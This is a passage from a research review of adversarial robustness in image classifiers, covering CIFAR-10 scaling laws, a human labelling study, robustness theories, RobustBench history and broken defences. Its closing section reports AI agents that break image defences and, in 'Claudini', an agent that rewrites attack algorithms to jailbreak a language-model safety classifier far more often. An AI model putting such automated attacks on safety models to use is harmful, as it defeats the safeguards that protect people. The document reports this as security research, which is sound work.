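The ceiling depends more on the choice of formula. The record model's loss is about 0.70, and nobody has observed a loss near the floor of 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues inferred that floor from how the curves slow down, and two of their three methods use formulas that contain a floor by design. The simplest method has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, or about 88% accuracy. That loss is below the floors of 0.56 and 0.55, or about 84% accuracy, that the other two methods give for the same images. With perfect images, the most elaborate method puts the ceiling at 87% instead of 90%.

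Converting loss to accuracy adds more doubt. A straight line fits the observed models very well, but it predicts 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. Some of the remaining loss may also not represent errors. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which teaches a network never to be fully confident, so it has some loss even when all its answers are right.

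The scaling laws alone are therefore good evidence of slow progress but much weaker evidence of a fixed ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for separate evidence of a ceiling by showing people the attacked images.

### The human study

Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model got wrong, as did GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images. The people worked at home or in the office over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered version of each image after seeing the attacked one.

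On average, a person labelled about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 got 1,160, or 44%. To estimate accuracy on the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right about the 7,371 images the model had labelled correctly:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4. The human figure is very close to the main scaling law's ceiling of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that both are below 100% because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

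They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the model gave the same wrong answer. One horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The rest showed no clear object. LLNL put some of the attacked images into a public quiz.

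Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273 in the test, and the scores become:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 7,371 correct, 73.71% | 7,371 correct, 79.49% |
| Model's correct images plus the average person's | 9,046 correct, 90.46% | 8,945 correct, 96.46% |

The model is no more robust in the second column than in the first, because it classifies the same number of images correctly and only the total has changed. Even if the study is right about every invalid image, the gap between the model and the human estimate remains about 17 points.

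### How far the human figure can be trusted

Three people are a very small sample, and these three belonged to the group whose forecast the study was meant to check. They also knew the images had been altered. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the sample size and invite others to add to the estimates.

The count of invalid images depends on the number of labellers, because under the rule as stated, another labeller can turn an invalid image into a valid one but never the reverse. A study with thirty people and the same rule would probably find fewer than 727 invalid images. Lucky guesses also lower the count. If all four labellers guessed at random, two or more would be right about 5% of the time.

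The attack did not cause all of the human errors. People scored roughly 89% on the unaltered versions of the same images, about 25 points better, so about 300 of the average person's 954 errors would have occurred without the attack. The attack caused the other 650 or so, which make up about 6.5% of the test set. By this estimate, the accuracy limit due to attacks spoiling images is nearer 93% than 90%. The images were also unusually difficult, since the model had mislabelled 632 of them before any attack.

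Nobody checked the assumption that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. If they got 1% wrong, the human estimate would fall from 90.46% to 89.7%, and if they got 5% wrong, it would fall to 86.8%. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites a relabelling project, CIFAR-10H, in which people were uncertain about the labels of over a third of the CIFAR-10 images they saw. People can be uncertain about a label and still choose correctly, but this much uncertainty makes a perfect score on 7,371 attacked images unlikely.

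Removing the invalid images has a related problem, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for them only among the model's failures. An attack may also have spoiled some of the 7,371 images to which the model still gave the original label. If 500 of these were invalid, for example, the model's score on valid images would be 78.3% instead of 79.49%.

The most serious difficulty is that AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people who later looked at the images. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures do not measure how well people would do under an attack designed to fool people. No one can run such a test properly, because it would need the gradients of a human brain.

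*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) gives some idea of how much it matters which classifier an image targets. The experiment used 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people only 49% to 51% of the time on images aimed at it, no better than chance, but 65% to 72% of the time on images aimed at other classifiers, a difference of roughly 15 to 20 points. If people have weaknesses of their own, a test built around a network's weaknesses would miss most of the human ones.

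The figure of 90.46% is therefore best read as the share of these attacked images that a person can still recognise, not as a human score on the task that the networks face. Its match with the scaling law is also less striking given the other estimates, which run from 87% for a different version of the law to 93% after discounting ordinary human errors.

### Whether attacks within the budget really change what people see

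Other work supports the more basic claim that some attacks within the budget change what a picture shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that researchers should set budgets carefully and use human labellers where the true label becomes unclear. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls an altered picture an invariance adversarial example when its class changes for a human viewer but the classifier keeps its old answer.

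A classifier might be able to score well above the 90% ceiling, although Bartoldson and colleagues write that perfect robustness is "impossible". If an attack alters a picture of a horse so that people now see a dog, a classifier could in principle still answer "horse", and RobustBench would count that as correct. Part of such a high score would therefore reflect a failure to detect real changes in the picture.

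In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small image changes computed on a robust network strongly altered which object people saw, but changes computed on ordinary networks did not. The experiments mostly used ℓ2 limits and a single architecture.

Robust networks seem to force the attacker to alter the object itself. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures, trying to make them call a soccer ball a cube. The attack fooled an ordinary model with noise that left the ball looking round, but it fooled a highly robust model by making the ball look like a cube. If this holds for CIFAR-10, the share of invalid images will grow as models improve, so the count of 727, which comes from one model in 2024, is not a fixed property of the test.

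Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two pictures attacked at 8/255. Most of the audience saw a road in the picture of a house and a mountain in the picture of the sea, matching the model's answers. The demonstration used two chosen pictures and a short list of possible answers, so it cannot show how common such cases are. Fort and two of the four researchers behind the 2024 study also co-wrote McDonald and colleagues' paper, so this support comes from a small group of people.

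### Replications and disputes

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated either the scaling study or the human study on CIFAR-10. The closest studies used different tasks.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 ImageNet models under attacks with no perturbation budget, such as coloured geometric masks and changes of artistic style. Ten times the training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 points, and ten times the model size by about 13. These are diminishing returns of the same general kind as on CIFAR-10, but the attacks lacked the worst-case search for each model's weak points that makes the CIFAR-10 test strict, and the study did not test for a ceiling. Six people who labelled pictures with one kind of mask were more than 93% accurate at every mask strength, so it is possible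 to design attacks that fool models but leave the picture recognisable.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much compute it takes to push an attack's success rate below 10% on text classifiers built from language models of different sizes. For spam detection, that compute grew roughly as the 0.6 power of model size. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much, so defence took a smaller share of total training compute as models grew. On CIFAR-10, no amount of compute used so far has brought the attack's success rate close to 10%. Text classifiers face different attacks, so the paper's result does not contradict the 2024 forecast, but it is a reason not to extend that forecast to language models.

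*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) puts the ceiling much lower. It derives a limit from uncertainty about the correct labels and finds an unavoidable error of up to 32.7% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of only 2/255. That would cap certified accuracy at about 67%, just above the 65% that Melis and colleagues have proved at that budget. If the same limit applied to true robust accuracy, at least 6 points of the record model's 73.71% would have to be failures that no attack has found yet. That seems unlikely, since stronger attacks have found very few more failures in models of this type. The limit probably does not apply to a test in which every image has one fixed label.

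Other researchers dispute how close the record model is to human vision. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that neural networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision". For each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including the record model, they altered random noise until the network confidently assigned it to a class. The result almost always still looked like noise to people, and only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals. Reznik and colleagues found a similar gap in a further 17 robust ImageNet models. These models agreed with individual people on 67% of the images, while people agreed with one another on 81%. The models with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people than the others.

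Both results are consistent with the count of 727, because both teams used images far outside the perturbation budget. But they limit what can be concluded from that count, since people and the record model may be confused by some of the same attacked photographs and still disagree widely about other images.

Bartoldson and colleagues want future attacks to produce only valid images, and in the meantime suggest removing invalid ones from the test. Removing them would be hard on a leaderboard, because AutoAttack produces different altered images for every model. People would have to label thousands of new images for each entry, and the scores would no longer come from a procedure that anyone can rerun.

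## 2018 to 2026: theories of why robustness is hard

Scaling laws can predict slow progress without explaining it. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several explanations that lead to different forecasts. Some imply a limit on robust accuracy that no method can exceed, while others imply only that higher robust accuracy requires more training images, more network weights or lower clean accuracy.

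### High-dimensional geometry

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in the file. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) suspected that adversarial examples arise because such spaces have so many dimensions. They studied an artificial task in which a model must distinguish points on a sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere with the same centre.

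*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on whether adversarial examples are curable, describes a network that was trained on a million points to tell two spheres apart and made no errors on 10 million others. But its learned boundary was an ellipsoid that lay outside the gap between the spheres along most of its axes, so it would still misclassify some points on them. Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound for this task that links a classifier's error rate to the average distance between a point and the nearest error. In many dimensions, even very rare errors can lie close to typical points.

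Measuring each point's distance from the centre solves this task perfectly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a stronger result, a proof that adversarial examples are inevitable even for perfect classifiers. The proof assumes that images of one class are not extremely concentrated in any part of pixel space. Photographs probably violate this assumption, because natural images of a class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions and so occupy a tiny part of the space.

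### Too few training images

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves, for a problem with two classes, that a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robustness. Each example in the problem is a list of d numbers. The average example is θ in one class and −θ in the other, where the entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. Each example is its class average plus random noise, with a standard deviation that grows as d^(1/4). For d = 3,072, that is about 7, up to a constant factor.

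With so much noise, a single number reveals almost nothing about the class, but thousands of numbers together reveal a great deal. One training example is enough to build a classifier with 99% accuracy. If an attacker may change every number by up to ε, the number of examples needed becomes roughly

n ≈ ε² · √d

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples, which is around 55 times for d = 3,072.

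The proof uses a simple attack. After the learner has seen only a few examples, its estimate of each entry of θ is still small. The attacker subtracts this estimate from new examples of the first class and adds it to those of the second. The learner then cannot distinguish the two classes, so no algorithm can do better than guessing. With more training examples, the estimates grow until cancelling them would require a perturbation larger than ε.

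The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. If every number in the input is either −1 or +1, a classifier can round each one to the nearer value. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding layer to networks for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, and the networks needed far fewer images to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

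"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, classified almost all of its training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. The paper's theory predicts that more training images would raise the record for accuracy under attack, and added images have driven most of the rise since 2020.

The theorem explains the success of synthetic images less well. It limits what any algorithm can learn from a given set of examples, yet images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set raised robust accuracy by 6 points. The original images must already have contained enough information for the higher score, so the apparent shortage of data was partly a weakness of the training methods.

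### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a problem that unlimited data would not solve. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%.
- Each of d weak features equals a small number η times the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

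With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one is nearly useless alone, but their average lies 0.03 on the correct side of zero with noise of only 0.01, so it gives the right label over 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 cannot flip the strong feature but can move the average to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the classifier wrong over 99% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. To score higher on clean examples, it has to trust the weak features in the 5% of cases where the two kinds disagree. But the attacker can make the other 95% of cases look just like those. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for this problem

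robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error rate

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This limit is real, but it applies only to having both kinds of accuracy at once. If CIFAR-10 worked the same way, models near the limit could become more robust only by losing clean accuracy. Robust models do have somewhat lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. But clean and robust accuracy have risen together among the record holders since 2017, so the earlier models were not at any such limit.

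### Useful but fragile features

Several of the same researchers then looked for weak features in real photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x. If each image has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful when that average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image to make the average as low as possible. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

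To find out whether fragile features carry real information, they built a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network calls it a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.

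The new network classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The features people see in the pictures were then consistently matched with the wrong class, but the network still scored 43.7%. The attack must have added patterns that people don't notice but help identify real cats.

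This also helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both have probably learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and the ones that learned most from these images were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

Researchers dispute how real these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues built CIFAR-10 training sets containing only fragile or only robust features, and tried four ways of learning from them, three of which use no labels. In the worst case, fragile features gave 31% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, while robust features gave 79%. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The shortcuts still work on new test images, though, so the original experiment's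 result still holds.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause of adversarial examples. Their theory predicts that robust training will be harder and often produce less accurate classifiers, because it removes some of the evidence a network could use. It does not specify how accurate a classifier could be using robust features alone. They also describe an artificial problem where ordinary training learns fragile features, but robust training finds a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy.

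### How many weights smoothness needs

A robust classifier has to be smooth, meaning that its output changes little when its input does. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. For n training examples with d numbers each, and a model with p weights, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least about

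L ≥ √(n · d / p)

Fitting the examples at all takes only about n weights. Fitting them smoothly, with L near 1, takes about n · d.

The law holds when the model fits some noise in the labels. In high dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant over most of the data, so the chance that any particular smooth function matches n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p different functions. For a fair chance that one of them fits, p must be at least nd/L².

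Bubeck and Sellke's proof relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extend the law to other distributions.

For CIFAR-10, n · d is about 154 million. The largest networks of 2020 had 267 million weights but reached only 57% without added images, so having more than n · d weights is not enough. The law also measures smoothness in straight-line distance and concerns the fit to training images, while the leaderboard's main test uses the ℓ∞ limit and new images.

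Bubeck and Sellke speculate that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion weights, ten to a thousand times more than robust networks had at the time. They assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension far below the number of pixel values. But the usual training set has only 1.28 million images, and they cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Those two figures give roughly 50 million weights, which existing networks already exceed. This range is too wide to test the law against the ImageNet record.

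### Perceptual manifolds

Two recent theories concern how trained networks represent features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then activate many of them at once. The overlap in a non-robust model was about twice that in a robust one. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap by discarding fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. On that account, the drop in overlap is a side effect of the change that Ilyas and colleagues described.

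Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. The manifold for "cat" includes many photographs of cats, but also any noise that the network classifies as a cat with that much confidence.

To sample these sets, they altered random noise until it passed the threshold. Then they measured how up to a million samples varied. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

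(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

When the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this equals k. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Set of images for one class | Participation ratio, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 |

An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, also had a high ratio, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

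Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills nearly all of image space, so every image, including every picture of a dog, lies close to it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is still too large for an attack, because the standard budget allows at most 3. But in real networks, the measured distance fell almost to zero as the dimension neared its maximum.

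Across 18 networks with different robust accuracies, a lower dimension went with higher robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues take this as support for their view that robustness requires networks to match the low dimension of natural images. There are several reasons to doubt that the dimension is the cause:

- They did not train any network to have a lower dimension and then check whether it became more robust. Adversarial training could produce both changes, or robustness could itself lower the dimension.
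- The way they collected samples builds in part of the correlation. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is so fragile that a slight change makes it call noise a cat, the sample is still almost the original noise, and the participation ratio stays near 3,072. A robust network needs larger changes, which pull the samples toward shared patterns.
- The 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks. Their confidence is typically 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. For a robust network, the threshold selects only extreme images, which may vary less.

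The relationship between dimension and robustness is also loose. One network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, so a network can be considerably robust even when the ratio for some classes stays close to the maximum. A direct test would be to lower the dimension without training on attacked images, then run AutoAttack.

### The case that robustness is achievable

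If two classes contained nearly identical images, no classifier could be robust on both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether CIFAR-10 has this problem by finding the closest pair of training images with different labels. At least one pixel value differed by 0.212 of the full range, or 54 steps out of 255. An attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, so changing both images would reduce that difference by at most 16 steps.

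They then proved that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. It measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image changed by less than r is still closest to its own class. For CIFAR-10, r is about 27 steps, more than three times the budget.

Yang and colleagues use this result to argue that the trade-off is not inevitable. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is large enough to give each class the weak features of the other. Neither appears to be true of CIFAR-10.

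Their proof doesn't show how to find the classifier without a list of all possible cat pictures, which nobody has. The proof would also hold for random labels, provided that images with different labels were far enough apart. So it rules out one kind of limit but is little help in judging how hard robustness is to learn. In their experiments, networks did well on attacked training images and much worse on attacked test images. Dropout, a common remedy for this gap that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised TRADES's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 10-step PGD attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. These results are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' view that the main difficulty is learning to handle new images.

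The other main argument is based on human vision. Schmidt and colleagues object to proofs that apply to every possible classifier, because these would apply to people too, and people can still recognise most adversarial images. But these images are usually designed to fool neural networks rather than people, and Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reports in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that some also affect people.

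The 2023 "wormholes" experiments found the same, but with fairly large changes to the images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the ℓ2 size of these changes at up to 30, while the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. People saw each picture for up to 0.8 seconds, and random changes of the same size had no effect. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 size of only about 6, a fifth of the experiments' maximum. The experiments therefore don't show whether people have similar weaknesses within the standard budget, so human vision is good but incomplete evidence that high robust accuracy is possible.

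### Which theories imply a limit

| Theory | What robustness would require | Limit or price |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Gilmer and colleagues | Extremely rare errors | Price |
| Sample size, Schmidt and colleagues | Many more training examples | Price |
| Trade-off, Tsipras and colleagues | Lower clean accuracy | Limit on having both |
| Fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues | Classifying without fragile features | Price, of unknown size |
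| Smoothness, Bubeck and Sellke | About n · d weights | Price |
| Perceptual manifolds, Salvatore and colleagues | Far fewer accepted images | Neither, unless the link is causal |

Only the trade-off theorem and the proof that adversarial examples are inevitable imply a limit on robustness, and both depend on assumptions that CIFAR-10 probably does not meet. There is stronger evidence for the theories that robustness requires extra resources, particularly the theory that it requires more or better training images, because that theory predicted what later raised the record.

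Robustness could still be out of reach if it requires too much computing power. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which two AI alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about this. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough data and a large enough network. Yudkowsky, anticipating this argument, had already said that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the flaws. More data and larger networks have since raised robust accuracy, as Christiano expected. But the 2024 estimate that human-level performance would take 10³⁰ operations is closer to Yudkowsky's view, at least for existing methods.

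## 2024 to 2026: the leaderboard and the research around it

The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has not changed since mid-2024. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models in its main test, none from work dated after 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel used the same number of models, with the same range of dates. No later entry seems to have appeared since.

Sorting the 98 models by the date of the work shows that new entries had thinned out before they stopped:

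| Date of work | Models listed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 18 |
| 2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 23 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 0 |

The ten models from 2024 come from only six papers, two of which were not attempts at the top score. MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing each combine a robust network with an ordinary one. Both reach a clean accuracy of about 95.2%, slightly higher than the ordinary classifier on the leaderboard (94.78%), while keeping robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%. The top score alone does not reflect this improvement.

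The organisers do not appear to have announced that the leaderboard is closed, and they still say in their documentation that they will be "happy to add a better attack". As of late August 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March that year, and its software package had last been released on 11 April. The code project had only six open issues, so a large backlog of ignored submissions is unlikely.

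On 16 August 2024, in one of the last known submissions, mrteymoorian (2024) submitted several MeanSparse models on the project's GitHub page and claimed the best results yet on all four main leaderboards. An adaptive attack showed that the CIFAR-10 claim was wrong, but the original score of 75.28% is still cited. Bunzel ranks models by their AutoAttack scores and so names MeanSparse as the most robust.

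### New training methods, tested on small networks

Researchers have kept publishing adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. *AdaGAT* (2025), for example, trains a second network to guide the one it is meant to make robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent case because it compares its method, A3, with similar methods from the previous five years.

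A3 is a small module near the end of a network. It learns a mask over the network's channels (groups of signals) and uses it to calculate a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for each channel. During training, the network computes a weakened version of the signals, multiplied by one minus the factor, and a strengthened version, multiplied by one plus the factor. The loss pushes the weakened version to do better on attacked images than the strengthened one. After training, the network classifies images using only the weakened version.

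Gonçalves and colleagues added A3 and earlier modules to ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and used the 2017 form of adversarial training:

| Added module | Year | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 2021 | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 2021 | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| FPCM | 2023 | 49.92% | 46.14% |
| EMFF | 2025 | 51.04% | 45.84% |
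| FTA2C | 2026 | 52.03% | 45.42% |
| A3 | 2026 | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Every module raises the PGD score, but two of them lower the AutoAttack score. A3 adds 9.5 points under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack. It widens the gap between the two scores from 5 points to 11, which may mean that it makes gradients less useful to an attacker. Testing this would require an adaptive attack.

As expected, none of these scores comes close to the record. Even among ResNet-18 networks, A3 is 5 points behind one that RobustBench has listed at 52.48% since 2022, which was also trained without added images. Gonçalves and colleagues kept to the training settings of earlier papers to compare the modules fairly. That is a sensible way to test whether a module helps, but it gives little evidence of whether the module would still help a network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

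A3 could probably qualify for the leaderboard, but its mask formula includes random noise. An entrant would have to remove the noise or hold it constant when classifying to meet RobustBench's rule against randomness.

### Larger models and other attacks

Research on larger models has often used attacks that RobustBench does not score. For example, Zimmerli and colleagues used such attacks to test ImageNet models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their results bear on whether training on the huge datasets of recent years makes models more robust.

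The largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a curated collection of unlabelled images, had the lowest average attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models, which match images to text, came close but were trained on about 155 times as many images. Most versions of CLIP, an earlier model of the same kind, did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the cause is the low quality of images and captions collected from the web.

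They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered with coloured geometric masks. The networks became robust to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours. This is a familiar weakness of adversarial training, which mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training.

Robust vision-language models have become a separate research topic. Papers from August 2026 include ReACT-CLIP, a defence that runs during classification, and a method for tuning a model's text prompts. Defences that run during classification are hard to fit within RobustBench's rules, which exclude any that run an optimisation loop for each image.

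In hindsight, excluding random defences looks like a good decision. Diffusion purification, one such defence, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classifying the image. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review combined with a testing tool, reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that this defence collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies did not prevent this.

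Talluri also reports two findings about models the rules do allow. Li and co-workers found in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, and an attack called Margin Decomposition beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Neither finding has visibly changed the top of the leaderboard, and Talluri does not report how much Margin Decomposition improved on AutoAttack in those 16 cases. The review is also careless in places. Talluri writes that AutoAttack lowered most published scores by more than 10 points, but Croce and Hein found drops that large in 13 of 49 cases.

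### One character

In 2024, Carlini gave a talk to alignment researchers called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. It included a recorded demonstration on a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference.

The defended classifier had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini ran the attack code that came with the defence, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, an increase the defence's developers had tried to explain in their paper. Carlini then changed one character in the code so that the attack moved each image in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to about 5%.

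The talk does not name the defence, but it was probably SABRE, which appeared at the same conference. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes attacks on four successive versions of SABRE. Correcting one line of the original evaluation code brought robust accuracy to zero. The developers added a new component, and changing one more line brought the score below that of the undefended baseline. The third version's robust accuracy fell to zero when Carlini disabled one line during the attack. Carlini broke the fourth version by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

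SABRE is not on RobustBench, so its failure did not affect the leaderboard. But it shows that the warnings of 2018 had done little to change how some researchers and reviewers worked. Reviewers at a top conference let the paper through even though an attack had made the model more accurate, which is an obvious symptom of gradient masking.

### AI agents that attack defences

Carlini said in the talk that two days were enough to tell whether an image defence works. Few people have the skill to do this, and their time is limited. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it instead.

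They began with about 612,000 preprints from the previous ten years. Filtering left just over 10,000 that seemed to concern adversarial examples, of which 1,652 seemed to propose defences. From these they chose 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different methods, spent a few hours trying to run the code for each, and managed to reproduce 46. Most of the others failed for mundane reasons, such as software libraries that no longer work. RobustBench's requirement that researchers submit the trained model itself seems wise given these failures.

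The 46 papers provided 51 working implementations, and Carlini and colleagues added 24 simplified ones with short, readable code from a self-study course. For each defence, the agent gets the source code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

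General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works through the steps a human attacker would take. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations reached each step with two of Anthropic's models:

| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence as one function from image to label | 15 | 31 |
| Get gradients through it | 12 | 22 |
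| Make a one-step attack work | 8 | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 6 | 11 |

More attempts failed at the first step, which is ordinary programming, than at any other. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that the old version does not have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also never found a fix when gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, a problem that had earlier defeated human evaluators. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference.

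Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher scores in the version of the paper presented at a conference in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified defences. These appear to be the latest published results, and the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have become far better at programming since then, so 37% is best treated as a lower bound for current models.

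Even the older agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March 2025 tests. At the higher price, one attempt on each of the 98 models in the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would cost less than $400, excluding computing time. Agents could therefore run the adaptive attacks that many entries may not yet have been tested against.

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues went beyond applying known attacks by having an agent repeatedly rewrite existing attack algorithms for language models. On one set of dangerous requests, the new algorithms succeeded up to 40% of the time against a safety model, compared with 10% or less for existing methods. *ARMOR++* (2026) uses agents to attack deepfake image detectors. A vision-language model examines each picture, and a language model adjusts the attack's settings.

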